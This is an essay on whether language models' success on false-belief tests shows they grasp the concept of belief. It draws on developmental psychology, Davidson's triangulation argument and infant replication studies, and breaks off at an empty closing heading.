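# Whether passing false-belief tests shows that language models have the concept of belief

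## The false-belief task and how it is given to a language model

Developmental psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether young children understand that another person can be mistaken. The experimenter tells a story in which a character lacks some information, then asks a question whose right answer depends on the character's mistaken belief. Researchers have recently given the same stories to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the models now pass many of the tests. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved 75% of the tasks in a battery by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, about as many as a six-year-old does.

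These scores bear on an older question in philosophy. Donald Davidson argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and so understands that a belief can be false. It must be able "to have a belief about some belief", as he put it (quoted in Roskies, *Davidson on Believers*). If having beliefs requires this understanding, do language models' test results show that they have it?

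### Maxi, Sally and the crayon box

In a 1983 study, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children aged three to nine a story about a boy called Maxi. Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue kitchen cupboard, and he goes out to play. While he is away, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. The children had to point to where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he came home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi did not see his mother move the chocolate. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

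Hundreds of experiments followed. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 of them and found that accuracy rose steadily with age. At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time, and from there the odds of a right answer roughly tripled with each year, which implies about 75% correct answers at 56 months. Children under about three and a half scored reliably worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two cupboards, because they kept naming the place where the chocolate really was.

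A child might understand false belief and still fail because the story is too long or the question confusing. Wellman and colleagues considered this possibility and found that some changes to the task helped, such as presenting the move as a trick on Maxi. It made no reliable difference whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look, what he would think or what he would say. The changes that helped did so about equally at every age, so scores still rose about as much with age. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's understanding of belief itself changes during these years.

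Maxi's story is an unexpected-transfer task, in which someone moves an object while the character is away. The other standard form is the unexpected-contents task. A child sees a crayon box, says that it holds crayons, opens it and finds candies. The experimenter then asks what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box. The experimenter can also ask what the child thought was in the box before opening it. Wellman and colleagues found that children judged their own earlier false beliefs no more accurately than other people's, and that the two forms were about equally hard.

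The best-known transfer story comes from a study of autism, *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985). A doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, a second doll, Anne, moves it to her own box, and Sally returns. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble, then asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning. Every child answered both control questions correctly, so a wrong answer about Sally could not come from losing track of the marble. Of 27 children without a diagnosis, whose average age was about four and a half, 23 answered the question about Sally correctly on both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children failed it both times. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith interpreted this as a specific difficulty in attributing beliefs,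 since the autistic children had a higher average mental age than the children with Down's syndrome.

On the second trial the marble was moved to a third possible place, the experimenter's pocket, and the children who failed pointed there. They were answering based on where the marble actually was and had no fixed preference for one position.

Adding a third place to the test can also cast doubt on a pass. *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs*, an article in Neuroscience News, describes experiments in which the researcher Fabricius and his colleagues used three boxes in the Maxi story. Maxi's mother moved the chocolate from the blue box to the green one, and the red one stayed empty. Young children answered "blue" half the time and "red" half the time. This is what one would expect from children who reason that Maxi did not see the move and so will get it wrong,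 without working out what he believes. With two boxes, Maxi can only be wrong in one way, so the same reasoning always gives the right answer. The 1985 results fit poorly with this account, because most of the children without a diagnosis passed with three places to choose from.

### The true-belief control

Control questions about the marble show that the child has followed the story, but not how the child arrived at an answer about Sally. To find that out, researchers use a true-belief control, which changes the story as little as possible so that the character is not mistaken. In this version, Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble, so she will look for it in the box.

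Suppose a model always names the place where the object started. It would score 100% on 100 false-belief stories, and a tester who used only those stories would report that it grasped false belief perfectly. On 100 matching true-belief stories, in which the character sees the object being moved, it would score 0%. Its score over all 200 would be 50%, the same as guessing at random between the two places. A model that always named the object's current place would also score 50%, by getting only the true-belief stories right. A model can score well on both sets only if its answers change with what the character saw.

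A high score on false-belief stories therefore means little without the score on their controls. An average of the two can also mislead, since 75% might come from scoring 75% on each kind of story, or from scoring 100% on one kind and 50% on the other by guessing between two answers.

Another rule someone might follow is to always name the place mentioned last in the story. Sean Trott and colleagues guarded against this in a set of passages published in 2023, which several later studies have reused. The set has 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages, half of them false-belief stories and half true-belief stories. Every passage mentions each place twice, and the versions vary which place is mentioned first and which is mentioned last. The closing sentence is about what the character thinks in half the passages ("John thinks the book is in the ...") and what he does in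 the other half ("John looks for the book in the ...").

### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. During training, the network reads a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

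Developers call the product of this stage a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question from an exam paper with the next question instead of an answer. Developers therefore usually add post-training, which makes the model follow instructions, converse or reason at length. Post-training for OLMo 2, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI began to release in November 2024, used examples of good responses, then pairs of responses with one marked as better, and finally problems where a program can check the answer and reward the model for getting it right. A reasoning model has had further training to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

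A test result for a base model may not hold for the chatbot built on it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions across 17 models and found that post-training raised accuracy overall but lowered it on some kinds of passage.

### Asking a question and comparing completions

One of the two ways to give a false-belief story to a model is to add a question at the end, such as "Where will Sally look for her marble?", and read the reply. This method is the closest to how children are tested, and it works with any model that answers questions, including commercial ones whose inner workings are secret. However, it mixes two abilities, since a model may answer wrongly because it handles the instruction badly.

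Alternatively, the researcher stops the story partway through its last sentence and compares the probabilities the model gives to two completions. This works with base models too, and it shows how strongly the model favours one answer. But the researcher needs access to the probabilities, so most such studies use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained numbers for anyone to run.

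Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, express the comparison as log-odds: the log-probability of the starting place minus the log-probability of the place where the object ended up. Say that John puts a book in a box and leaves, and someone moves it to a basket. The passage ends "John thinks the book is in the", and the model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10. (The other 0.60 is spread over all the other words it might have used, and the comparison ignores it.) Then

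log-odds = ln 0.30 − ln 0.10 = ln (0.30 / 0.10) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

A positive value means that the model gives the starting place a higher probability than the final one, and a negative value means the reverse. Here the model gives "box" three times the probability of "basket", which counts as correct if John was out of the room.

In the control, John watches the move. If the model gives "box" 0.24 and "basket" 0.12, the log-odds are ln 2, or about 0.7. The model still favours "box", which is now wrong, so it gets one of the two passages right, as it would by always naming the starting place. But the log-odds are about 0.4 lower than in the false-belief passage, so the change in the story shifted the model's probabilities somewhat in the right direction, though not enough to change its answer.

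Researchers therefore report sensitivity and accuracy separately, and the two can differ widely. Trott and colleagues ran the 192 passages through 41 open-weight models from five families, released between 2023 and 2025. In 14 of the models, the log-odds shifted reliably with what the character had seen. Average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%, and the best was 74.5%, from 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. In the 2023 study, 613 people each completed one passage, and about 83% answered correctly. The sample left out the leading commercial models, and the models it included are well behind those of late 2026, so current models may score higher.

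Results from the same 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 show why the controls are needed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the base model at the end of its main text-prediction stage. When the closing sentence said what the character "thinks", the model was right on 93.8% of the false-belief passages, a higher score than most of Wimmer and Perner's groups of older children achieved. It was right on only 18.8% of the matching true-belief passages. These scores average about 56% and are close to what a rule of always naming the starting place would produce. When the closing sentence described an action instead, the model did better on true belief (89.6%) than on false belief (54.2%). In the pooled studies of children, the choice between "think" and "look" made no reliable difference.

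### What a pass might show

If a model does well on both kinds of story, however the last sentence is worded, one can draw three conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that the model gives correct answers. A stronger one is that it represents the character's belief, meaning that something inside it stands for where Sally thinks the marble is, separately from where the marble is, and the answer depends on it. The strongest is that the model has the concept of belief, and so understands that what Sally has is a belief, which may be true or false.

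Hu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about language models arises because some researchers ask whether a model's answers match people's, while others ask whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They give the example of a machine that looks up every product in a stored multiplication table. It gives the same answers as someone who works them out, but nobody would conclude that it had learned how to multiply. They also discuss the mirror test, in which animals show self-recognition by touching a red mark on their own forehead when they see it in a mirror. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to pass this test by raising its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot's success is no evidence that it recognises itself, but it doesn't discredit the test for animals either, because they don't follow that rule.

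It is harder to test whether a system that represents beliefs also has the concept of belief. Suppose a program keeps a ledger that lists the last place where each character saw the object. It would answer all 192 of Trott's passages correctly, including the controls. Because it tracks something that differs between characters, one could fairly say that it represents what Sally takes to be the case. But it could not handle Mary and the crayon box, because Mary's mistake comes from the picture on the lid and she never saw the contents. A programmer could add a rule for labels, and another for characters who hear a lie. Even then, the ledger might hold "Sally: basket" beside "marble: box" without the program treating the mismatch as an error that Sally could discover and correct.

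## Davidson's argument that a believer must know that beliefs can be false

The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that only a creature with a language can think. He argued for this in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), and returned to it in "The Emergence of Thought" (1999) and other late essays. He was mostly concerned with animals. In "Rational Animals" he also mentioned computers, but declined to say whether their origin is the only thing that keeps them from being rational. His argument is relevant to the false-belief task because it connects language and thought through the concept of belief.

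Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, lists the premises of the 1982 version:

1. Any propositional attitude requires a background of beliefs.
2. Having a belief requires having the concept of belief.
3. Having the concept of belief requires having a language.

A propositional attitude is a state, such as believing, hoping or fearing, whose content one can state in a clause beginning with "that", as in "she hopes that the rain will stop". If Davidson's premises are true, a creature without a language has no propositional attitudes.

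Few people dispute that the other attitudes depend on beliefs. The Turkish-language article *Language, Thought and Turing* (Akoğlan, 2024) gives the example of someone who plans to see Wes Anderson's new film. To have that plan, she must believe that he has made one and that a cinema is showing it. The other two premises need more defence.

### Error and surprise

In "Thought and Talk", Davidson argues that a dog would need the concept of belief to believe that there is a squirrel in the tree. His argument starts with a person who has to understand a stranger without a dictionary or a translator. Ellis's *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains the method with a speaker who says "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit passes. The listener cannot tell what the word means without knowing what the speaker believes, and she cannot tell what he believes without knowing what his words mean. She therefore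 starts by assuming that he believes roughly what she does about the things in front of them, which suggests that "Gavagai" has something to do with rabbits.

An interpreter has no use for the notion of belief as long as she and the speaker agree. Suppose that one evening he says "Gavagai" when she can see that the animal in the long grass is a cat. She could decide that the word covers cats as well as rabbits, but then many other things he has said might make no sense. It may be simpler to conclude that he mistook the cat for a rabbit. She has now separated what he holds true from what is true. Davidson thought that we understand the concept of belief by making this separation, and wrote that "error is what gives belief its point."

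"Rational Animals" gives the example of a man who believes that there is a coin in his pocket. He is right only if there is one. If he reaches in and is surprised to find nothing, he comes to believe that his earlier belief was false. Davidson concluded that having the concept of belief means having the concept of objective truth, the idea that things are a certain way whatever anyone thinks about them. He also took surprise as a sign that someone has the concept of belief, because he thought nobody could be surprised without it.

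Davidson's notion of surprise is narrower than the everyday one because it requires the thought that one was wrong. A slamming door makes a sleeping cat jump, but the cat need not have had any view about the door. Language models are trained to reduce a quantity called surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.01, the surprisal is ln 100, or about 4.6. Training therefore corrects a mismatch between the model's predictions and the text, but a high surprisal is no evidence that the model has the thought that it was wrong.

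I find his best case for the premise in a later paper.

In *Externalisms*, the opening paper of a 1996 conference on his work, Davidson imagines a creature that reacts in the same way to cows and to convincing fake cows. One could say that it mistakes the fakes for cows, or equally that it reacts to anything cow-shaped and never goes wrong. Davidson thought that the creature can make a mistake here only if it understands that it can misclassify things. Without that understanding, it has a habit of reacting but no concept of a cow, so it cannot believe that something is a cow. Akoğlan reports the same requirement from "The Emergence of Thought", that a creature with a concept must understand that it could misapply it.

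*Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) calls Davidson's defence of his premises overly compressed and unconvincing. Ellis finds that Davidson offers little reason to think that an interpreter's method reveals what belief is, and that what he does offer already relies on the importance of interpretation. An interpreter needs the idea of error to describe a creature as mistaken, but it is much less clear that the creature needs it too.

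### Triangulation

Davidson had no proof that the concept of belief requires a language, so in "Rational Animals" he offered an analogy with surveying. A woman bolted to one spot can see which direction a tree is in, but not how far away it is. If she can walk, she can work out the distance by taking a second sighting. Suppose she sees the tree at 45 degrees to her path, walks 10 metres, and then sees it at 45 degrees looking back. The tree is 5 metres from the path. Davidson thought that someone who could never move would not only be unable to answer the question of how far away the tree is, but the question would have no content for her.

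Davidson argued that the idea of an objective world also requires two points of view, which must belong to two creatures. *Externalisms* develops this argument with the example of a lioness stalking a gazelle. Her behaviour has many causes, including the light reaching her eyes and the activity in her nerves. An observer who says that she is responding to the gazelle is choosing one of these causes. If a second lioness joins the hunt, the observer can look for a cause that the two animals share, which is the gazelle rather than the activity in either one's nerves. Error also becomes possible, since one lioness may react when the other does not. Because each watches the other as well as the gazelle, the lionesses can notice when their reactions differ. Davidson called this arrangement triangulation.

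The philosopher Montminy distinguishes two roles that triangulation has in Davidson's argument. It determines which cause a creature is responding to, and it makes the concept of objective truth available. Davidson therefore denied that a Robinson Crusoe who had always been alone would have any thoughts.

Davidson thought the lionesses have no beliefs either, because triangulation is necessary for thought but not sufficient. They would also need to communicate in a language, so that each could take the other to be talking about a world they share. Davidson conceded that this was an unhelpful answer, since anything with a language already has thoughts. James reads him as offering necessary conditions that are not sufficient even together. Davidson did not expect anyone to define thought in terms of something simpler.

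Ludwig agrees that the idea of error needs two perspectives, but argues that one thinker can supply both. Suppose someone sees what she takes to be a man on a hillside, then walks closer and finds a withered tree. She knows that men do not turn into trees, so she has to give up one of her beliefs. If she has the concept of a false belief, she has a use for it here, even with nobody else around. Ludwig also doubts that a second creature settles what a thought is about. When two people exclaim at the same television news, their reactions have many causes in common, including the screen, the signal, the studio and the event.

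### Three readings of "the concept of belief"

Adina Roskies distinguishes three things Davidson might have meant by the concept of belief. On the robust reading, a person has the concept if she can attribute possibly false beliefs to others and knows what would make those beliefs false. The false-belief task tests this, since Sally's belief is false and she holds it because she was out of the room.

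On the deflationary reading, a believer only has to understand that things may not be as he takes them to be. The man with the empty pocket understands this even if he never thinks about anyone else's mind.

On the intermediate reading, a person has the concept of belief if she can attribute representational states to herself and others, even if she lacks some of what the robust reading requires. For example, a child might explain that her father is at the cupboard because he thinks the biscuits are there, but be unable to work out what he would think if someone moved them while he wasn't looking.

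Roskies finds no passage in which Davidson requires the robust concept of belief, and argues that he meant the deflationary one. Davidson equated the concept of belief with the concept of objective truth. He also took surprise as the sign that someone has the concept, and a person can be surprised at her own mistake without attributing a belief to anyone else. Triangulation also does not require either party to work out what the other would believe after missing an event.

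"Thought and Talk" fits this less well, since the interpreter in that essay has to attribute a mistake to someone else. But Davidson was describing how people come to understand belief, and they might have to do something demanding to arrive at a simple idea. The essays are easiest to reconcile if the idea is just that one can be wrong, and no one can acquire it without dealing with other speakers. Roskies rejects the argument on all three readings, largely because of evidence from infants, young children and animals.

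If Davidson did mean the deflationary concept, the false-belief task is a poor test of it. A child who cannot work out what Sally thinks may still know that their own beliefs can be wrong. A child or a model can also answer correctly about Sally without facing any chance that its own belief about the marble could turn out to be false, because the storyteller has settled where the marble is. The standard question closest to Davidson's coin example is the one in the crayon-box task about what the child believed earlier. Tests of how language models treat their own errors come closer to his requirement than Sally's story does.

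### What follows for language models

Davidson's premises imply that a creature without language has no beliefs, but not that every creature with language has them. Similarly, a driving licence requires adequate eyesight, but adequate eyesight does not show that someone has a licence. Even if having the concept of belief requires language, a model's fluent English does not show that it has the concept.

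Ludwig also quotes Davidson as holding that linguistic communication is enough to show a grasp of the contrast between what one believes and what is so. By communication, Davidson meant an exchange in which each party has the idea of a shared world and correctly takes the other to have it too. His claim therefore applies to a language model that exchanges fluent messages with people only if the model has that idea, and whether it does is close to the original question of whether it has the concept of belief.

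The premises don't settle what test scores show, either. On Davidson's view, a model that lacks the concept of belief has no beliefs, so good evidence that it lacks the concept is also evidence that it believes nothing. If the deflationary concept is the one that matters, a low score on false-belief stories is weak evidence that the model lacks it. A high score does not prove that the model has the concept, because the premises give a requirement for belief but no performance that would be enough to show the concept is present. Real surprise would be enough for Davidson, but a researcher would first have to show that the model had discovered a false belief and not just changed its output.

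Davidson thought that a grasp of error affects behaviour. One sign he gives in *Externalisms* is a willingness to change one's mind because the change fits further observations, not because other people disagree. A chatbot that drops a correct answer as soon as a user objects does not show this sign. One that keeps the answer under pressure, but gives it up when shown a measurement that contradicts it, comes closer. A researcher would need many such exchanges to tell the two patterns apart, and Sally's story does not include any.

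### Whether text or conversation can supply triangulation

A model trained only on text learns from an enormous record of other people's triangulation. Farmers and vets saw cows, wrote about them and corrected one another. Cows affect the model only through what these people wrote, so it has no reaction of its own that could differ from theirs.

Training corrects the model whenever its prediction departs from the text, but Davidson held that correction does not by itself give a learner the idea of error. A child who says "table" when adults do, and is corrected when she goes wrong, has so far learned only to go on as they do. She must also understand that "That's a table" can be false, whatever anyone says. Prediction training rewards a match with what people wrote, so it fits Davidson's description of going along with the crowd. Post-training on problems with checkable answers rewards being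 right, but it is still a form of correction, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say what more a learner needs to get the idea of error.

Conversation gives the model a partner, and the two respond to each other. But they usually lack an object that both can respond to independently. If a user types that there is a cow in her garden, the model has only her report to respond to. A poem or a piece of code on the screen is a better candidate, because the text is available to both of them and the model may notice a mistake that the user has missed. However, Davidson's own examples are things that creatures perceive, and a sceptic could deny that a model perceives the text it processes.

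Shanahan (2024), in *Talking about Large Language Models*, argues that conversation is not enough for belief. When people disagree, they can go and look, and so "triangulate" on objective reality. A trained network cannot do this by itself, and a program that lets it take turns with a user gives it no other access to the world. Shanahan is more willing to speak of belief when the whole system can consult outside sources and correct itself. He has reservations about images, since a system that says "dog" may be responding to a kennel in the picture, and about robots that run on language models, because those models learned language from text and not from joint activity with other speakers.

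These are recommendations about how to use the word "belief". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says he never meant to deny that such systems could have beliefs. He thinks the word naturally applies when someone can walk over to a pot, see whether it is full of water and report back, and that it fits better as systems gain senses and ways of acting. Many of the models people now use can search the web and run code, so his doubts about the bare network do not apply to those systems unchanged.

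Davidson discussed machines in an essay on Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a questioner exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. According to Akoğlan, Davidson objected that the questioner can't know what the machine's words are about unless she sees how it deals with objects and events that she can observe too. If a friend turned out to be made of silicon, Davidson would still regard the friend as a person, and would change his mind about what people can be made of. A false-belief story sent to a model as text has the same limitation as Turing's test, since the marble and the basket exist only in the words. Akoğlan concludes that we cannot currently tell whether language models think, but suggests that we might be able to tell with a robot or a model that has several senses.

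Other philosophers think more than evidence is missing. Astapova-Viazmina (2026), in *Davidson's Triangulation and Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Ukrainian, uses Davidson's story of Swampman. Lightning destroys Davidson and, by chance, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy greets his friends and goes home, but Davidson denied that it would mean anything by "house", because it never learned the word in a setting that could give the word meaning. Astapova-Viazmina argues that an AI system without a history in a shared world risks remaining a "semantic zombie" in the same way.

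Unlike the Swampman, a language model has a history that connects it with other speakers, though only through what they wrote. It uses "house" as it does because millions of people used the word for houses. Davidson's example leaves open whether such an indirect history is enough. Ludwig argues that having a concept depends on what a thinker can do now, not on how it gained that ability. On that view, a model would not need to have lived among cows and farmers, but it would need to be able to apply the idea of error when a case called for it.

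In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) reject the objection that a model without senses cannot represent the world. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have stable dispositions to act. Their conclusion, even if right, would not satisfy Davidson, because a model could represent cows accurately and still have no idea that its representations might be wrong.

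### The circularity worry

Suppose a model passes every false-belief story and every true-belief control. Applying the concept of belief to Sally means believing that she believes the marble is in the basket. So the model applies the concept in its answer only if it has beliefs, and on Davidson's view it has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.

Someone who denies that models have attitudes can accept every test result without changing their view. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, for example, grants that chatbots produce fluent and informative text but argues that this text is meaningless. On such a view, a model that produces "basket" has produced the right word without making any judgement about Sally. By contrast, hardly anyone doubts that a four-year-old child has beliefs about marbles, so experimenters can take those beliefs for granted and ask whether she also has beliefs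 about beliefs.

Roskies raises a related doubt about the premise. Having beliefs about one's beliefs seems to require already being able to believe things, so belief looks more basic. Davidson could reply that neither comes first, since he thought attitudes and concepts arrive together. Two things can depend on each other without contradiction, as buying and selling do. But then nobody can first establish that a model has the concept of belief and then use this as independent evidence that it has beliefs.

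Someone who denies that a model has the concept of belief can also argue in a circle. If she dismisses the model's answers because it has no beliefs, and says it has no beliefs because it lacks the concept, she has given no reason for either claim. She needs a separate reason, such as that the model doesn't share a world with other speakers, but that reason weakens as systems become able to see, act and check what they have said. Davidson's interpreter has a similar problem with the man who says "Gavagai", because she knows neither what he means nor what he believes. She attributes meanings and beliefs to him together, and keeps those attributions if they make sense of what he later says and does. By that standard, a model's correct answer about Sally is one piece of evidence that it has the concept, and how strong that evidence is depends on the rest of the model's behaviour.

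## The view that one can believe without having the concept of belief

A creature may be able to have beliefs without having the concept of belief, just as people digested food before anyone knew what digestion was. If a creature can believe that the cup is on the table without understanding what a belief is, Davidson's condition is mistaken. A language model could then fail every false-belief test and still believe that Paris is in France. The tests would measure one of the model's abilities, but they would not show whether it has any beliefs.

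Roskies argues for this view from evidence about children. Several philosophers who work on language models also omit Davidson's condition from their proposed tests for belief.

### Roskies's dilemma

Roskies first considers the concept of belief in its robust sense, which is the ability to attribute false beliefs to others, and asks what would show that a child has it.

Perhaps only the standard false-belief task tests for a robust concept of belief. If so, most children lack that concept until they begin to pass the task at about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and they understand what other people tell them. It is hard to deny that they believe things, so having beliefs can't require the robust concept.

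Alternatively, experiments that time how long infants look at a scene may show that children have the concept of belief at 15 months. If so, the concept can't require language, because children can say very little at that age. Whichever evidence one accepts, one of Davidson's premises fails.

The infant evidence counts only against the premise that the concept of belief requires language. Someone could accept that evidence and still hold that a language model without the concept has no beliefs. If infants have the concept, three-year-olds presumably have it too, and fail the standard task because the story or the question is too hard for them. They would then no longer be an example of believers without the concept. The view that models can believe without the concept therefore has more support if the infant findings are wrong.

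### The infant experiment

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, tested 56 infants with a method that needs no words. It relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events they do not expect. Each infant watched a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box, which stood opposite a yellow one, and then saw her reach into the green box twice more. Next came one of four events:

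| What the woman saw | Where the toy ended up | Where she should think it is |
|---|---|---|
| The yellow box moved and came back; the toy stayed put | Green box | Green box |
| The toy moved to the yellow box | Yellow box | Yellow box |
| Nothing; the toy moved to the yellow box behind her closed doors | Yellow box | Green box |
| The toy moved to the yellow box; she closed the doors and it moved back | Green box | Yellow box |

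Finally, the woman reached into one of the boxes and kept still while the researchers timed how long the infant looked. In all four versions, infants looked longer when she reached into the box where she should not have expected to find the toy. If they had expected her to reach where the toy really was, the pattern would have reversed in the two false-belief versions. When she had seen the toy move to the yellow box, they looked longer if she reached into the green one, so they did not just expect her to return to the green box.

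Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that infants have a rudimentary understanding that people act on beliefs, which may be wrong. They also considered a simpler explanation, that infants have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. This rule fits all four versions of the experiment, and a program that recorded where each person last saw each object would follow it perfectly. Onishi and Baillargeon preferred their own explanation partly because, in other experiments, infants had predicted where someone would search even when she had to infer the toy's location from clues.

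*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) describes a widely cited proposal that falls between these two positions. It holds that infants "register" another person's belief, meaning that they can keep track of it in simple cases but not when it depends on the person's other mental states.

### Attempts to repeat the early findings

The 2005 experiment had only seven infants in each of its eight groups, and some larger studies have failed to find the effect. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017), in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, tested 43 infants of about 18 months with a toy tomato, then another 79 after changing the procedure on Onishi and Baillargeon's advice. In the second version, infants looked for an average of 18.1 seconds when the woman reached where she had left the tomato, and 16.5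 seconds when she reached where it really was. The difference was not reliable, and it was in the opposite direction to the prediction. Neither version copied the original exactly, so the changes may have affected the results.

Powell and colleagues suggest that infants may notice that someone does not know where a toy is, without working out where she thinks it is. They would then have no reason to expect her to reach into one box rather than the other. This would also explain the original result of a helping task, which the team did reproduce. A woman left a toy tiger in one of two boxes, and while she was out a colleague moved it to the other and locked both. When she came back and tugged at the empty box, 59 of 94 infants went to the box with the tiger. To help in this way, an infant need only realise that she wants the tiger and doesn't know where it is.

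Other researchers track toddlers' eyes to see where they look just before a person acts. In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that 25-month-olds looked towards where a mistaken person would search. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, by Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), did not find this in 48 two- to three-year-olds, or in a second test of 78 children aged 25 months. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, by Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), then tested 160 toddlers with the original films. Two of the original researchers were on the team. Only about half of the toddlers looked towards where the person was about to act. If toddlers do not anticipate the action, where they look can't show what they take the person to believe.

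An even simpler test gave a similar result. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested whether people's gaze would differ depending on whether someone knew where an object was. The gaze of 703 adults did, but that of 521 toddlers did not differ in the predicted way.

Poor measures may explain some of these failures, but probably not all. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025), the pupils of 18-month-olds responded when an object was not where it should have been, so the measure worked at that age. They did not respond when a person with a false belief acted against it. The Bayes factor was 0.15, so the data were nearly seven times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. However, they did not respond when a person acted against a true belief either,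 so the result is not evidence of a special difficulty with false beliefs.

*A theoretically driven meta-analysis of implicit theory of mind studies* (2020) reports that most of the early findings that replicate come from tasks about what someone knows rather than what they falsely believe, which fits Powell and colleagues' suggestion. *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, a reply by many researchers to defenders of the early findings, calls the question open. The evidence that infants have the robust concept now looks weak, so the three-year-olds who can talk are a better case for Roskies.

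### Whether young children only partly believe

A follower of Davidson can accept that three-year-olds lack the robust concept of belief and deny that they are full believers. In "The Emergence of Thought", Davidson observed that we can describe mindless nature and thought, but have no good vocabulary for what lies between them. On this view, we say that a two-year-old "thinks" the ball is under the bed because we have no better word for her state.

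Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) describe how the concept of belief might develop in two steps. Infants and toddlers first respond in a practical way when dealing with a misinformed person. At preschool age, they become able to step back and judge that the person's belief misrepresents how things are. The theory concerns how children understand other people's beliefs, and it doesn't show that toddlers' own beliefs are incomplete. But if the concept develops in stages, a child could meet Davidson's condition gradually.

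A follower of Davidson still has to say what the two-year-old's state lacks that a belief has. She looks for the ball under the bed, tells her brother to look there too, and stops when she finds that it is somewhere else. The obvious answer is that she does not understand that she might be wrong. Roskies could reply that this understanding is an additional ability, and that the child's belief about the ball is complete without it.

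A stronger defence uses the deflationary reading, since a child may understand that she can be wrong and still give the wrong answer about Sally. *Turkish preschoolers show an advantage in their understanding of their own representational change* (2026) tested 316 children aged 40 to 61 months with a chocolate box that held crayons. They found it easier to report their own earlier mistake than to say what another child would think. Wellman and colleagues' pooled data showed no such difference, and Turkish has a separate verb for thinking something falsely, so the result may not hold in other languages. If it does, some children have the deflationary concept before the robust one, and their failure on the Sally test does not show that they have beliefs without the concept Davidson had in mind.

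### Whether a surprised infant knows she was wrong

Davidson took surprise as the sign that someone has the concept of belief. Roskies replies that infants and monkeys can be surprised, so the concept does not require language. Her main example is an experiment that the psychologist Karen Wynn published in 1992. Infants of about five months saw a toy, which Wynn then hid behind a screen. While they watched, she put a second toy behind it, then lowered the screen to reveal either two toys or only one. The infants looked longer when there was only one, as if they had added one and one. They also seemed able to subtract, as long as the numbers were no larger than three.

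Roskies thinks an infant can recognise, without words, that the world can differ from how she takes it to be. The infant does this by forming an image of two toys, comparing it with what she sees, and trusting her eyes over the image.

However, a system can do all this without judging that it was wrong. A self-service checkout stores the weight of each product, compares it with the weight in the bagging area, and stops the sale if they differ. The measured weight overrides the stored one, but nobody thinks the machine has discovered an error in its beliefs. An infant is far more complex than a checkout and may well understand her mistake, but her longer looking doesn't show that she does, because she would also look longer if she expected two toys, saw one, and now simply expected one.

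Apart from Davidson's question, psychologists disagree about what longer looking means. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, review ten years of joint studies by more than 200 laboratories and point out that an infant who looks longer might be surprised, interested or confused, or might prefer what she sees. The usual tasks rarely distinguish these possibilities. Measuring pupils has not settled this. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, showed 21 infants, aged nine to ten months, events that broke expectations in four domains, including number, and found no clear response across them. With so few infants, the study could have missed a small effect.

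The distinction between registering a mismatch and recognising an error protects Davidson's view. But Roskies welcomed surprise as a test because it seemed to offer evidence of the concept of belief that did not depend on language. If every surprised look might show only that a creature has registered a mismatch, then only a creature that can say "I thought there were two" will pass, and the test no longer independently supports the claim that the concept needs language.

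If Roskies is right about infants, Wynn's experiment shows that they have the deflationary concept very early, so it gives no example of a believer who lacks it. Roskies's case against requiring the concept for belief rests instead on her argument that belief is more basic than reflection on belief. A model that never registered its own mistakes could therefore still be a problem case for someone who accepts everything she says about children.

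### Accounts of belief in language models

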